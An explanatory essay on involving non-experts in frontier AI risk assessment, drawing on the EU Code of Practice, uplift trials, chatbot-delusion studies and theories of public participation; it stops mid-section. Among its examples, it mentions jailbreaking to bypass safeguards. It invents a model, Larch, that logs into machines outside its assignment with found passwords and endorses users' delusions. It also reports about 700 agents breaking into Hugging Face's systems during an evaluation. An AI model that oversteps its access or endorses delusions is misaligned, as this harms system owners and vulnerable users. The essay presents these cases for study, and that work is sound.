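# Non-expert stakeholder participation in evaluating frontier AI risks

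## What does a frontier AI risk assessment involve, and who is a non-expert stakeholder?

A frontier AI risk assessment involves identifying the harms an AI model could cause, estimating their likelihood and severity, and judging whether they are acceptable. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which today are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Specialists in machine learning, biology and computer security do most of the risk assessment, much of it inside the companies that build the models.

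Most of the people who would live with the consequences have no such training. Many frameworks urge developers to involve them, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that methods for doing so remain limited or underused. It is also unclear whether their involvement would make assessments more accurate and complete, or only easier for the public to accept. Some of the disagreement probably arises because "assessment" can refer to several jobs and "non-expert" to several kinds of people.

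### The stages of an assessment

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, contains one of the fullest official descriptions of frontier AI risk assessment. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the process as a loop in which the developer identifies risks, analyses them, judges them, reduces them, and starts again until every identified risk is acceptable.

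The assessors begin by choosing which harms to examine, and they may never test or set a threshold for a harm they leave out. The Code makes four compulsory: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer also compiles its own list of other harms. The Code includes public mental health only as one of many examples to draw on for that list, alongside the environment and economic security. Companies make similar choices in their own policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an April 2025 revision that separates "Tracked" categories of dangerous capability from "Research" categories that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The revision also moves persuasion out of the framework and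 into other company policies.

The next step is to test the model's capabilities, which are what it can do, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious software but almost always decline, while another with modest abilities may agree with nearly everything a user says. Testers use sets of exam-style questions, simulated tasks, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. They also run human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

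Test results are not yet estimates of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the missing step as a combination of scenario building, which maps the path from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which puts a likelihood and a severity on that path. The idea comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering, where analysts split an accident into smaller events and give each a probability. For a biological attack, a much simplified version would be:

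P(attack) = P(someone tries) × P(they make the agent, given that they try) × P(they release it, given that they make it)

An uplift study mainly helps estimate the middle term. If a model raises that term by 40% and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of an attack also rises by 40%, but whether the starting probability was tiny or worrying depends on terms the study doesn't measure. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on the state of the art in this kind of modelling, partly because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. The Code allows anything from a verbal score such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities and damages.

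Developers then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or giving access only to vetted customers. Testers try to get round these safeguards, for instance by "jailbreaking", which means phrasing a request to bypass the model's restrictions. Risk managers call the danger before safeguards "inherent risk" and the danger that remains afterwards "residual risk".

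The assessors compare the result with a risk threshold, a level of capability or estimated risk at which a developer or regulator commits to act. Older industries often state thresholds as probabilities of harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that this approach covers the possibility of harm but often leaves out context, such as who is likely to attack. Setting a threshold is also partly a value judgment.

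Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Under the Code, it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable; otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A model that crosses a threshold may still be released. In *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI promises not to deploy sufficiently dangerous models until it has built adequate safeguards, so it could release them afterwards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began a limited release two days later. Assessment continues after release, because user complaints and incident reports can reopen the earlier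 stages.

### Four groups of people

A non-expert has no specialist training in either AI or the risk being assessed, but may know a great deal about their own work, community or circumstances. Who counts as a non-expert depends on the risk, so a virologist would be a specialist in an assessment of pathogen risks but a non-expert in an assessment of psychosis.

Some of that knowledge is experience-based expertise, meaning relevant knowledge that people gain by living or working with a problem, without formal credentials. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025), one of several recent attempts to bring such knowledge into the design of AI systems, defends the same idea. Peer specialists in mental health services, who have been through psychiatric illness themselves and now support others, are a good example. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) argues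 that failure in peer support is "relational", so a chatbot's reply can presumably be factually correct and still damage the trust on which the work depends. A clinician with a checklist of factual errors could miss that damage.

An affected stakeholder is a person or group that a system may harm or benefit, whether or not they use it. Ziosi and colleagues report that one engineering standard's list of stakeholders for driverless cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. People can be affected by a risk without understanding it. For example, a pandemic would affect nearly everyone, but most people do not know how someone might start one.

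Other non-expert stakeholders are citizens who represent the public. Organisers of a mini-public, a small group that hears evidence and deliberates before giving a view, usually choose its members by lottery. Members need no special knowledge or unusual stake in the issue. Their standing depends on how the organisers chose them and on whether the group resembles the population it represents.

One person can belong to several of these groups. A peer specialist whose clients use chatbots has experience-based expertise and is also affected, and a lottery could place her in a mini-public as well. What counts as experience is also a choice. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), which compared human and AI answers to health questions, counted people as having lived experience of a condition if a partner or relative they lived with had it. An invitation to "the public" is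 therefore ambiguous until the organisers say whether they want people with relevant knowledge, people with a stake, or a representative group.

### The roles open to a non-expert

Participation can range from filling in a questionnaire to holding a veto. The table lists seven roles, roughly in order of how much control they give participants.

| Role | What the person does | What others still control |
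|---|---|---|
| Test subject | Attempts tasks while researchers measure the outcome | The question, the design and the interpretation |
| Source of reports | Describes harm they have seen or suffered | Which reports count, and as evidence of what |
| Rater | Scores a model's answers | The criteria and the choice of answers |
| Tester | Decides what to try in order to make the model fail | Which failures matter |
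| Reviewer of a draft | Comments on a written assessment | Whether to change the text |
| Judge of what is acceptable | Weighs the risk against the benefits | The estimate of the risk, and usually the final decision |
| Decision-maker | Votes on release or can block it | The advice that reaches them |

The first role is not participation in the assessment itself, as the largest published laboratory study of novices and AI shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who were given eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading LLMs, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked on tasks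 that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the trial's main measure. This difference is well within chance (P = 0.759). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference was not statistically significant either. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLM access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting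 a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and their successors are much stronger. For these reasons, the trial is not evidence that current models give novices no help.

The result depended on the 153 participants, but they did not assess any risks themselves. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that the participants had no part in the design. The researchers surveyed the participants' opinions, but as data for others to interpret. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and belief in the LLMs' usefulness fell among those who had access to them.

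The researchers chose the novices because their lack of knowledge let them stand in for an unskilled attacker. They did not represent the victims of an attack or the public. The same is true of the 57 self-described biology novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), who worked on computer-based tasks. A developer that counted either group as public participation would be stretching the term.

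People who report harm give assessors new information. The Human Line Project, a support group for people whose mental health has suffered in connection with chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise one's own illness, was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand accounts. This may be partly because those accounts describe worse cases, but it would also be expected if people in a delusional episode cannot recognise it. In that case, an inquiry that heard only from users would miss part of the harm. The accounts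 are unverified and come from people who chose to report, so they cannot show how common the problem is or whether chatbots caused it. The support group's head, Etienne Brisson, co-authored the paper, so the group contributed to the research as well as supplying the accounts.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave affected people a narrower role. Eighteen users who had experienced delusions supplied their chat transcripts, and the researchers replayed sections of these to newer models. The researchers chose the sections, took their 16 categories of behaviour from earlier work, and used another AI model to do the scoring. The users' transcripts still allowed the test to detect a problem that short invented prompts would have missed. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once they had 350 earlier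 messages as context.

The later rows of the table have fewer examples. The Code lists community-run evaluations, which would let outsiders act as testers, and community consultations as examples of suitable methods, but a developer can choose others. The closest example of draft review is the drafting of the Code itself. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including civil society organisations, took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but they commented on rules for assessments, not on an assessment of a particular model. Public judgement of acceptable risk has mostly only been proposed, for example through the panels of mixed stakeholders that Ziosi and colleagues mention. The Code leaves the final decision to the developer, who only has to describe whether and how outside input influences it.

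### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company has trained a new model, Larch, and wants to release it in eight weeks. The company's assessors examine three risks.

The first risk is help with biological weapons. In a laboratory trial with harmless materials, 9 of 60 novices using Larch complete the work, compared with 6 of 60 using the internet alone. The company's specialists disagree about whether Larch has crossed the company's threshold for "meaningful help to a novice". The people an attack could harm will probably never have used the model and can say little about how an attack might begin.

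The second is reinforcing users' delusions. Larch endorses a plainly delusional belief in 15% of short test conversations and 25% of long ones. The company has no threshold for this. Here the people at risk, or their families, can often describe in detail what went wrong.

The third risk is unauthorised action on other people's computer systems. Larch can work as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 4 of 1,000 simulated office jobs, it logs in to a machine outside its assignment with a password it found along the way. The machine's owner might not notice, and the company's cybersecurity threshold covers large-scale attacks but does not mention small trespasses. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a real and much larger case, in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that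 hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Four people outside the company have asked to give their views on Larch. They are a virologist; a peer support worker who was once convinced for three months that a chatbot was conscious and had chosen him; a self-taught woman who maintains a small town council's computers; and a retired bus driver selected by lottery.

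## How can better knowledge be told apart from greater legitimacy?

The four people who asked for a say on Larch might improve the company's assessment, or they might only make the public more willing to accept it. Political scientists have a list of reasons for public participation that separates these two effects, but people who use the list often treat them as the same.

The list comes from the political scientist Daniel Fiorino, whose *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* asks whether a technological society can remain democratic. In 1990 he gave three reasons for letting lay people influence decisions about risk. The normative reason is that people in a democracy have a right to a say, however good the experts are. The substantive reason is that lay judgments can be as sound as expert ones, or sometimes sounder, so participation improves the decision. The instrumental reason is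 that participation wins acceptance for the decision. The US National Academies report *Understanding Risk* uses the same three reasons and credits deliberation with making decisions both more rational and more legitimate.

Each of these reasons can hold without the others. If the peer support worker has a right to be heard, he keeps it even if he tells the company nothing new. If the company only wants acceptance, a good advertising campaign might be enough. The first reason needs support from a moral argument, the second from a comparison of assessments, and the third from a study of public attitudes.

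Fiorino's instrumental argument for participation combined the two effects, claiming that it makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. In his 1990 article, he surveyed public hearings, ballot initiatives, opinion surveys, negotiated rule-making and citizen review panels, and proposed criteria of democratic process for assessing them. A citizen panel could presumably meet such criteria and still endorse a bad estimate.

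### Lippmann and Dewey

The disagreement about what the public can contribute goes back at least to the 1920s. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens could not know enough about every public question to have a useful opinion on it. The philosopher John Dewey reviewed both books favourably, then gave his own answer in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), to which Lippmann never replied. *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* (Schudson, 2008) argues that scholars in the 1980s and 1990s turned this into a debate and made Lippmann its villain.

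On Schudson's reading, Lippmann was writing about people's positions, not their intelligence. Everyone, including experts, is an outsider to most of modern life. Lippmann wanted experts to describe the facts to elected officials, not to rule. He thought their influence should depend on staying apart from decision-makers and not caring what they decide. He also expected experts to speak for people who can't, such as the unborn. The public would step in occasionally, mostly by voting yes or no.

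Dewey agreed that investigation was work for experts. But he thought experts who never heard from the public would not know what it needed. He also thought ordinary people could judge how a finding bore on their common concerns, even if they could never have produced it. In his best-known illustration, the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

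Dewey and Lippmann would both leave the laboratory trial of Larch to specialists. Dewey's argument is much more persuasive for the delusions than for the biological risk, because nobody has experienced the biological harm yet. Lippmann's argument depends on experts who are independent of the decision, but the specialists who assess a frontier model often work for the company that wants to release it.

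### What better knowledge would look like

To test Dewey's claim, someone has to say in advance what would make one assessment better than another. Five things that an outsider could check make up most of an assessment's epistemic quality.

The first measure is coverage. An independent panel can count how many of the listed harms are plausible and distinct, and after the model's release anyone can check which of the harms that occurred were on the list. Implausible or duplicate entries have to count against the assessors, or they could score well by listing everything they can imagine. The second measure is the number of errors found, such as a misread trial or a test that the model could pass by memorising the answers. This count should include only errors that someone independent has confirmed, and give more weight to those that change a conclusion.

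Calibration, the third, means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which rewards calibration and also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose Larch's assessors make ten predictions about its first six months, such as "someone will publish a working jailbreak", and two come true. An assessor who gave every prediction a 20% probability scores 0.16. Another who gave 60% to the two that came true and 10% to the rest scores 0.04. Nobody can score an estimate of a one-in-a-million catastrophe this way, so the check only works for the more common steps that lead to a harm.

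Relevance is harder to measure. One test is whether the answer to a question could change a decision someone faces. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of farmers, who need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Similarly, the families of Larch's users might care less about how often Larch endorses a delusion than about which warning signs to look for.

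The last is honesty about uncertainty. Larch's laboratory trial had 9 successes in 60 against 6 in 60, a gap of 5 percentage points, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 7 points worse to 17 points better. A summary that reported "no significant uplift" without the interval would be true but would mislead most readers.

Some theorists, including Funtowicz and Ravetz, redefine quality so that it depends partly on who took part. This makes it impossible to test whether participation improves quality, because part of the answer is already in the definition. Beierle and Cayford take a more useful approach in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*. They judge participation against five social goals, and list improving the substance of decisions separately from including public values.

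### What greater legitimacy would look like

Legitimacy here means that people have good reason to accept an assessment. They can also accept one for bad reasons, for instance because the company hid the awkward parts. Legitimacy in this sense has three elements.

The first part of legitimacy is who was heard. The organisers can compare the people who took part with the people who may be harmed, and explain how they chose the participants. The second is how fairly the process ran, which includes whether participants got the evidence in time to read it, whether the company answered their objections, and whether anything they said could still change the result. The third is whether the outcome serves those affected. A company that listens politely to former sufferers and then releases a model that makes many more people ill has not served those affected. This third part depends on the facts,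 so a bad estimate can make the process less legitimate as well as less accurate.

### Four ways the Larch consultation could go

In the best case, the peer support worker points out that his own delusion took months to develop, while the company's "long" tests last an afternoon. The company then runs simulated conversations spread over several weeks and finds that Larch endorses delusional beliefs in 40% of them, up from 25% in the earlier tests. It publishes the new figure and credits him. The assessment is more accurate, and the company has listened to someone who has experienced delusions.

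The company could also learn more while treating people worse. It might search its users' private chats for signs of psychosis without asking them. This could well give a better estimate than the simulated conversations, but the people with psychosis would have no say in how their chats were used.

People can come to trust an assessment more even as it becomes less accurate. Suppose the company invites 40 people chosen by lottery, including the retired bus driver, to discuss the draft. The organisers are fair and everyone speaks. Many members find the interval from 7 points worse to 17 points better confusing, and some suspect the specialists of hedging. The company wants an agreed text, so it replaces the interval with "no meaningful increase in risk", and 34 of the 40 approve. More people now trust the assessment, but it is less accurate than the draft because the evidence never ruled out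 a large increase. The company is at fault, not the members, because it let a vote decide what the trial had found.

Finally, the company might ask the bus driver to rate 100 of Larch's answers for biological danger and call the exercise "public review". He can't tell which answers are dangerous, so his ratings are mostly noise. The people an attack could harm also have no more influence than before.

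### Do credibility, relevance and legitimacy affect one another?

The best-known research on scientific advice suggests that knowledge and legitimacy are entangled, although these examples treat them as separate. Cash and colleagues argue that people act on information only if they find it salient (relevant to their choices), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (fairly produced). A serious weakness in any of the three can be enough for people to ignore it. For example, governments ignored a large study of global biodiversity meant for them because they had little interest in its questions. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the better-known article from largely the same team, makes a similar claim, and *Volcano alert level systems* reports that the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies.

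The clearest case in the 2002 paper concerns groundwater in southwest Nebraska. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Local technicians measured the wells, and federal scientists did the complex modelling and had their work peer-reviewed. A district manager and a county farm adviser passed information between the groups. Cash and colleagues report that the resulting model was relevant, credible and legitimate. Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement, and when they wanted to limit pumping in the late 1990s, they lacked information that would persuade local people.

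This is decent evidence that one step can help in several ways, but much weaker evidence that the farmers made the model more accurate. Besides having no broker, the Texas districts lacked close links with university researchers and federal scientists. Cash and colleagues also define credibility as something people perceive, and note that people who can't check the science often judge it "by proxy", for example by who took part. By that definition, adding farmers to a panel could raise its credibility without changing the numbers in its report.

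The theory is also hard to refute because it allows for opposite results. Cash and colleagues say that involving more people may raise credibility, by bringing in local knowledge, or lower it, by making the science look political, and they admit that they have found no formula for the right balance. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) describes the trade-offs more concretely. A simple message is easier to use but leaves out uncertainty, as happened with the Larch panel. A fast answer leaves less time for checking, and including every viewpoint can slow the work until it is no longer useful. The paper's evidence comes from two workshops of 11 people each and eight interviews, all with scientists and policy makers, so it reflects how insiders see the trade-offs.

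Involving stakeholders before the expert analysis begins may ease some of the tension. Cash and colleagues describe an American climate assessment that began with regional stakeholder groups, who helped set the agenda, and then moved to more selective analysis by experts. For Larch, this would mean letting the peer support worker influence which conversations to test, but not deciding the count of delusional replies by vote.

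### The fair comparison

Suppose the company spends an extra $100,000 and two weeks on a group of people who have lived through chatbot delusions, and they find six serious failures that its specialists had missed. This sounds like a success for participation. But almost any competent extra effort would find something, so the result has to be set against what else the money could have bought:

Gain from non-experts = (quality with non-experts added) − (quality with the same time and money spent on more specialists)

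The former sufferers found six failures, so the company did worse by choosing them if two extra psychiatrists would have found nine equally serious ones, and better if the psychiatrists would have found only two. The count alone may not show which choice was better, because the former sufferers might find failures that no psychiatrist would think to look for, however long the company paid them.

How the comparison is set up can bias its result. The budget for participation should include the hours that staff spend explaining the model to newcomers. "More specialists" should mean the most useful ones available, so a company whose assessors are all engineers shouldn't compare a group of patients with another engineer. A randomised trial could make this comparison directly. The Nebraska case doesn't, because nobody built a second model with the same budget but without farmers.

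Only the substantive reason for participation, that it produces better knowledge, has to pass this test. Someone who thinks affected people have a right to be heard can accept that specialists would have found more failures and still want them to take part. They should then say that they are defending participation as a matter of fairness.

Organisers often ask participants whether they were satisfied because the question is easy to ask. Coglianese (2002), in *Is Satisfaction Success?*, advises researchers who evaluate participation in making regulations to look at the effectiveness, efficiency and equity of the resulting decisions rather than rely on such surveys. Coglianese also points out that a survey of participants leaves out everyone who didn't take part. For frontier AI, that is nearly everyone who could be harmed. Participants who have given up several weekends also have a motive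 to believe that their time was well spent.

Coglianese goes further in *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*, arguing that satisfaction could in many cases be a sign of a worse policy. For example, participants might agree on something comfortable for themselves and leave the burden to people who weren't involved. The 34 members who approved the Larch summary would probably have rated the organisers highly. The woman who looks after the town council's computers might rate them poorly, because the company dismissed four of her suggestions and argued with her for a week about the fifth, which turned out to be a real flaw.

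## What is extended peer review, and does the argument for it hold?

Extended peer review means that everyone with a stake in an issue joins the usual specialists in checking the quality of scientific advice about it. The woman who maintains the town council's computers was doing something like this when she found a flaw in Larch's assessment. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed the idea because they thought science's usual quality control was no longer enough for some policy problems. They think outsiders make scientific advice better, and in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) they deny that they are acting on a general wish for more democracy. Better advice is a substantive reason for participation in Fiorino's terms, so the argument depends on whether the assessments improve.

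### Post-normal science

The historian Thomas Kuhn used "normal science" to mean the routine puzzle-solving that scientists do between revolutions, while they agree on their methods and don't question the foundations of their field. Funtowicz and Ravetz call a problem "post-normal" when this routine can't settle it. They plot problems on two axes. "Systems uncertainty" is how poorly people understand the thing they are trying to predict or manage. "Decision stakes" are all the costs, benefits and value commitments that the parties have in the outcome.

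When both are low, the problem belongs to applied science, and standard techniques and statistics can handle the uncertainty. When either is moderate, it calls for professional consultancy, the kind of judgment people expect from a doctor or an engineer. Funtowicz and Ravetz think it is unrealistic to expect two safety engineers to produce the same hazard analysis of a complex plant. When either is high, the problem is post-normal. One of their examples is sea-level rise, because governments may have to start moving people out of low-lying cities long before anyone knows how fast the water will rise.

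Parts of a post-normal problem are still ordinary science. Counting how many novices finish the laboratory work with Larch is applied science. Deciding whether the difference between 9 in 60 and 6 in 60 amounts to "meaningful help" takes professional judgment. The question of whether anyone should release a model that might help start an epidemic is probably post-normal.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram is less well known than their shorthand for such problems, "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The shorthand lists four conditions that hold together, but on the diagram a high value on one axis is enough for a problem to qualify.

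Nobody can check a forecast for the end of the century against the truth before acting on it. Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore aim for quality rather than truth, and they think quality depends on managing uncertainty well and on what the information is for. They would judge advice by the process behind it, the product, the people who made it and the purposes it serves. Judging the process usually takes a fellow specialist, who can infer what a research report leaves unsaid. But a user can often tell whether a product works, and nearly anyone affected can have a view on the purposes.

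The wider group also brings "extended facts", which include anecdotes, informal surveys and official information published unofficially. The accounts of chatbot delusions that the Human Line Project collected are a good example, and they need checking like any other evidence.

### The argument, step by step

Funtowicz and Ravetz don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

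1. Ordinary peer review works when specialists share reliable methods and little outside their field depends on the result.
2. Many questions about risk are not like that, so specialists can't guarantee the quality of the answers by themselves.
3. People with a stake know things that specialists don't, and care more about whether official reassurances are sound.
4. The quality of advice depends partly on its purpose, which people with a stake can help to judge.
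5. Therefore, everyone with a stake should help to check the advice.

The doubts about ordinary peer review are reasonable. Funtowicz and Ravetz complain that the inputs to risk models are often experts' guesses, and that modellers may be able to compare their results only with other untestable models. Jackson and colleagues' workshop found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, which suggests that the complaint still applies.

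People with a stake can't necessarily fill the gap. If the specialists can't estimate how many people would attempt a biological attack, the retired bus driver can't either, and the company might do better to hire a criminologist. The diagram makes the problem worse by treating either high uncertainty or high stakes as enough to justify a wider circle of reviewers. Collins and Evans (2002), drawing on the sociologist Steven Yearley, point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that cosmology is very uncertain but has few practical consequences, so the need for wider review there is unclear. High stakes alone don't create the need either, since thousands of people may depend on a bridge but would mostly want engineers to check the load calculations.

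The best-supported claim is that affected people can know things experts miss. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite Lyme disease, a tick-borne illness that was unknown when local residents first noticed a pattern in its vague symptoms. They also point out that a correct measurement of a poison's average level can mislead, because it can hide dangerous peaks or harm to unusually sensitive people. Someone who lives near the factory releasing the poison may notice both. Similarly, sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, knew things about their land that government scientists missed after the Chernobyl accident.

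But the residents noticed the symptoms because they were living with them, and identifying the bacterium still took a laboratory. Far more people have a stake in a risk than have this kind of firsthand knowledge. Nearly everyone has a stake in preventing a pandemic, for example. Funtowicz and Ravetz expect critics to say that affected people are biased, and reply that experts are biased too. This is a fair point about a company's own specialists, but two biased groups can disagree indefinitely unless they have some independent way to find out who is right.

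In the shoe example, Dewey distinguishes noticing that something doesn't fit from knowing how to fix it. The step about purposes conflates these two abilities. Families can tell Larch's assessors that a count of delusional replies doesn't answer their question about warning signs. That would be a valid objection to the assessment's relevance even if the count were perfectly accurate.

So the premises support a duty to consult outsiders, answer their objections and let them influence the questions, but not a duty to give everyone with a stake an equal say over what a trial found. Funtowicz and Ravetz partly agree, since they say they are not contesting the technical expertise of qualified people in their accepted areas of work. They are less careful elsewhere, for example when they suggest that complementary medicine could be a model case of post-normal science. A patient is the best judge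 of whether she feels better, but it takes a controlled trial to find out whether the remedy caused the improvement.

### What NUSAP shows about a number

Funtowicz and Ravetz also designed a notation, NUSAP, to show specialists and outsiders how far they can trust a number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread describes how inexact the number is, as a margin of error does. Assessment is a judgment of how reliable the number is. Pedigree describes how people produced the number, which shows how close it is to a guess.

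Suppose Larch will have 10 million users, and the assessors want to know how many will need psychiatric treatment each year after the model has endorsed a delusion. They assume that 0.2% of users will bring it a delusional belief. They take the 25% endorsement rate from the company's long test conversations, and assume that one in ten of the users whose belief Larch endorses will need treatment:

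10,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 500 people a year

A summary for the public might give only the 500. With NUSAP, the company would have to publish something like this:

| Part | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 500 |
| Unit | Users needing psychiatric treatment, per year |
| Spread | 400 to 600, from sampling error in the test conversations |
| Assessment | Unreliable, and more likely too low than too high, because delusions can take months to develop |
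| Pedigree | 10 million: the company's sales forecast. 0.2%: a survey about a different chatbot. 25%: simulated conversations. One in ten: one psychiatrist's guess |

The narrow spread covers only one source of error. If the true endorsement rate is 40%, as the company might find in conversations lasting several weeks, the answer rises to 800. If the psychiatrist should have guessed one in a hundred, the answer falls to 50. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who found that random variation, which margins of error measure, tends to be small compared with the other uncertainties in big policy problems.

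The table gives the peer support worker several things to criticise. He might say that the unit leaves out people who lose a job or a marriage without seeing a psychiatrist, and that nobody asked their relatives. He probably can't say whether one in ten is right, because he has met only the people who came for help. Checking that figure would take a follow-up study of real users, and the pedigree entry makes it fairly obvious that the company should pay for one. A careful specialist could have filled in the table alone, so NUSAP is useful even to someone who rejects extended peer review.

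### Who counts as a peer?

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, agree that science needs knowledge from people without formal qualifications. But they object that Funtowicz and Ravetz widen the group of reviewers without saying where to stop, which they call the "Problem of Extension". They also complain that the theory treats different kinds of knowledge as interchangeable, and that people can disagree about whether an issue is post-normal.

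Collins and Evans argue that anyone with a stake in a risk has a political right to influence what society does about it, but only people with relevant specialist knowledge, certified or not, have a right to help settle the technical questions. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because they see the Cumbrian farmers as uncertified experts. They argue that lay people as such have nothing to contribute to the technical content of a debate. In their view, this also applies to scientists, who have no special authority outside their own specialism.

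This sorts the people around Larch unexpectedly, since even the company's machine-learning engineers are lay people when it comes to psychosis. The peer support worker and the woman who runs the council's computers are each experts on a small part of the assessment. The bus driver has a say in what risk is acceptable, but no role in interpreting the laboratory trial.

Collins and Evans also distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough to add to a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people in it. They argue that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field. The peer support worker would therefore not have to learn how language models work. An assessor could learn enough about peer support to use the worker's knowledge, or a scientist from a campaign group could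 represent him.

One of Collins and Evans's warnings about going too far is the case of AD-X2, a battery additive launched in the United States in the mid-1940s. Scientific advisers concluded that it had no significant effect, but companies and individual customers lobbied so hard for it that the director of the National Bureau of Standards lost his job. Protests from scientists got him reinstated. Collins and Evans count the customers as wrong, even though the customers had a stake and first-hand experience.

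Reviewers of Collins and Evans's paper objected before publication that nobody can identify the experts until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans answer that governments have to choose advisers before the science is settled. They exclude astrology from the fields that count as expertise, but admit they can offer little justification beyond their own commitment to Western science. This weak justification probably matters less for the former sufferers, whose knowledge overlaps with psychiatry, than it would for an astrologer.

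Yearley, one of those reviewers, asked whether the same reasoning would let only trained gallery-goers judge Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art. Collins and Evans reply that art exists for people to experience, so its audience has a better claim to judge it than the audience for physics has. Their reply also supports users' claim to judge chatbots, perhaps more than they intended, because people experience chatbots too. They also say that users' knowledge is integral to the design of cars and personal computers. By that standard, people who talk to Larch every day have relevant expertise on how it behaves in long conversations, though none on how to grow a virus.

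Jasanoff (2003) responded a year later in the same journal with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. A common objection to the approach is that somebody has to decide which questions are technical before anyone can reserve them for experts. For example, an engineer may have chosen the length of Larch's "long" tests as a technical detail, but that choice could make the tests miss delusions that develop slowly. I think this objection is a good reason for non-experts to help choose the questions, but not for them to decide the answers. Collins and Evans could accept most of it, since they say that specialists may be working on questions that don't match the public's concerns.

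### The climate bloggers

Ravetz himself gave the theory its hardest test. In late 2009, 1,073 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia appeared online. According to Skeptical Science's *The Fake Scandal of Climategate*, critics alleged that the unit's scientists had manipulated data, resisted requests for information and corrupted peer review. Official British inquiries later found no fraud, though the one the university commissioned criticised the scientists for a lack of openness.

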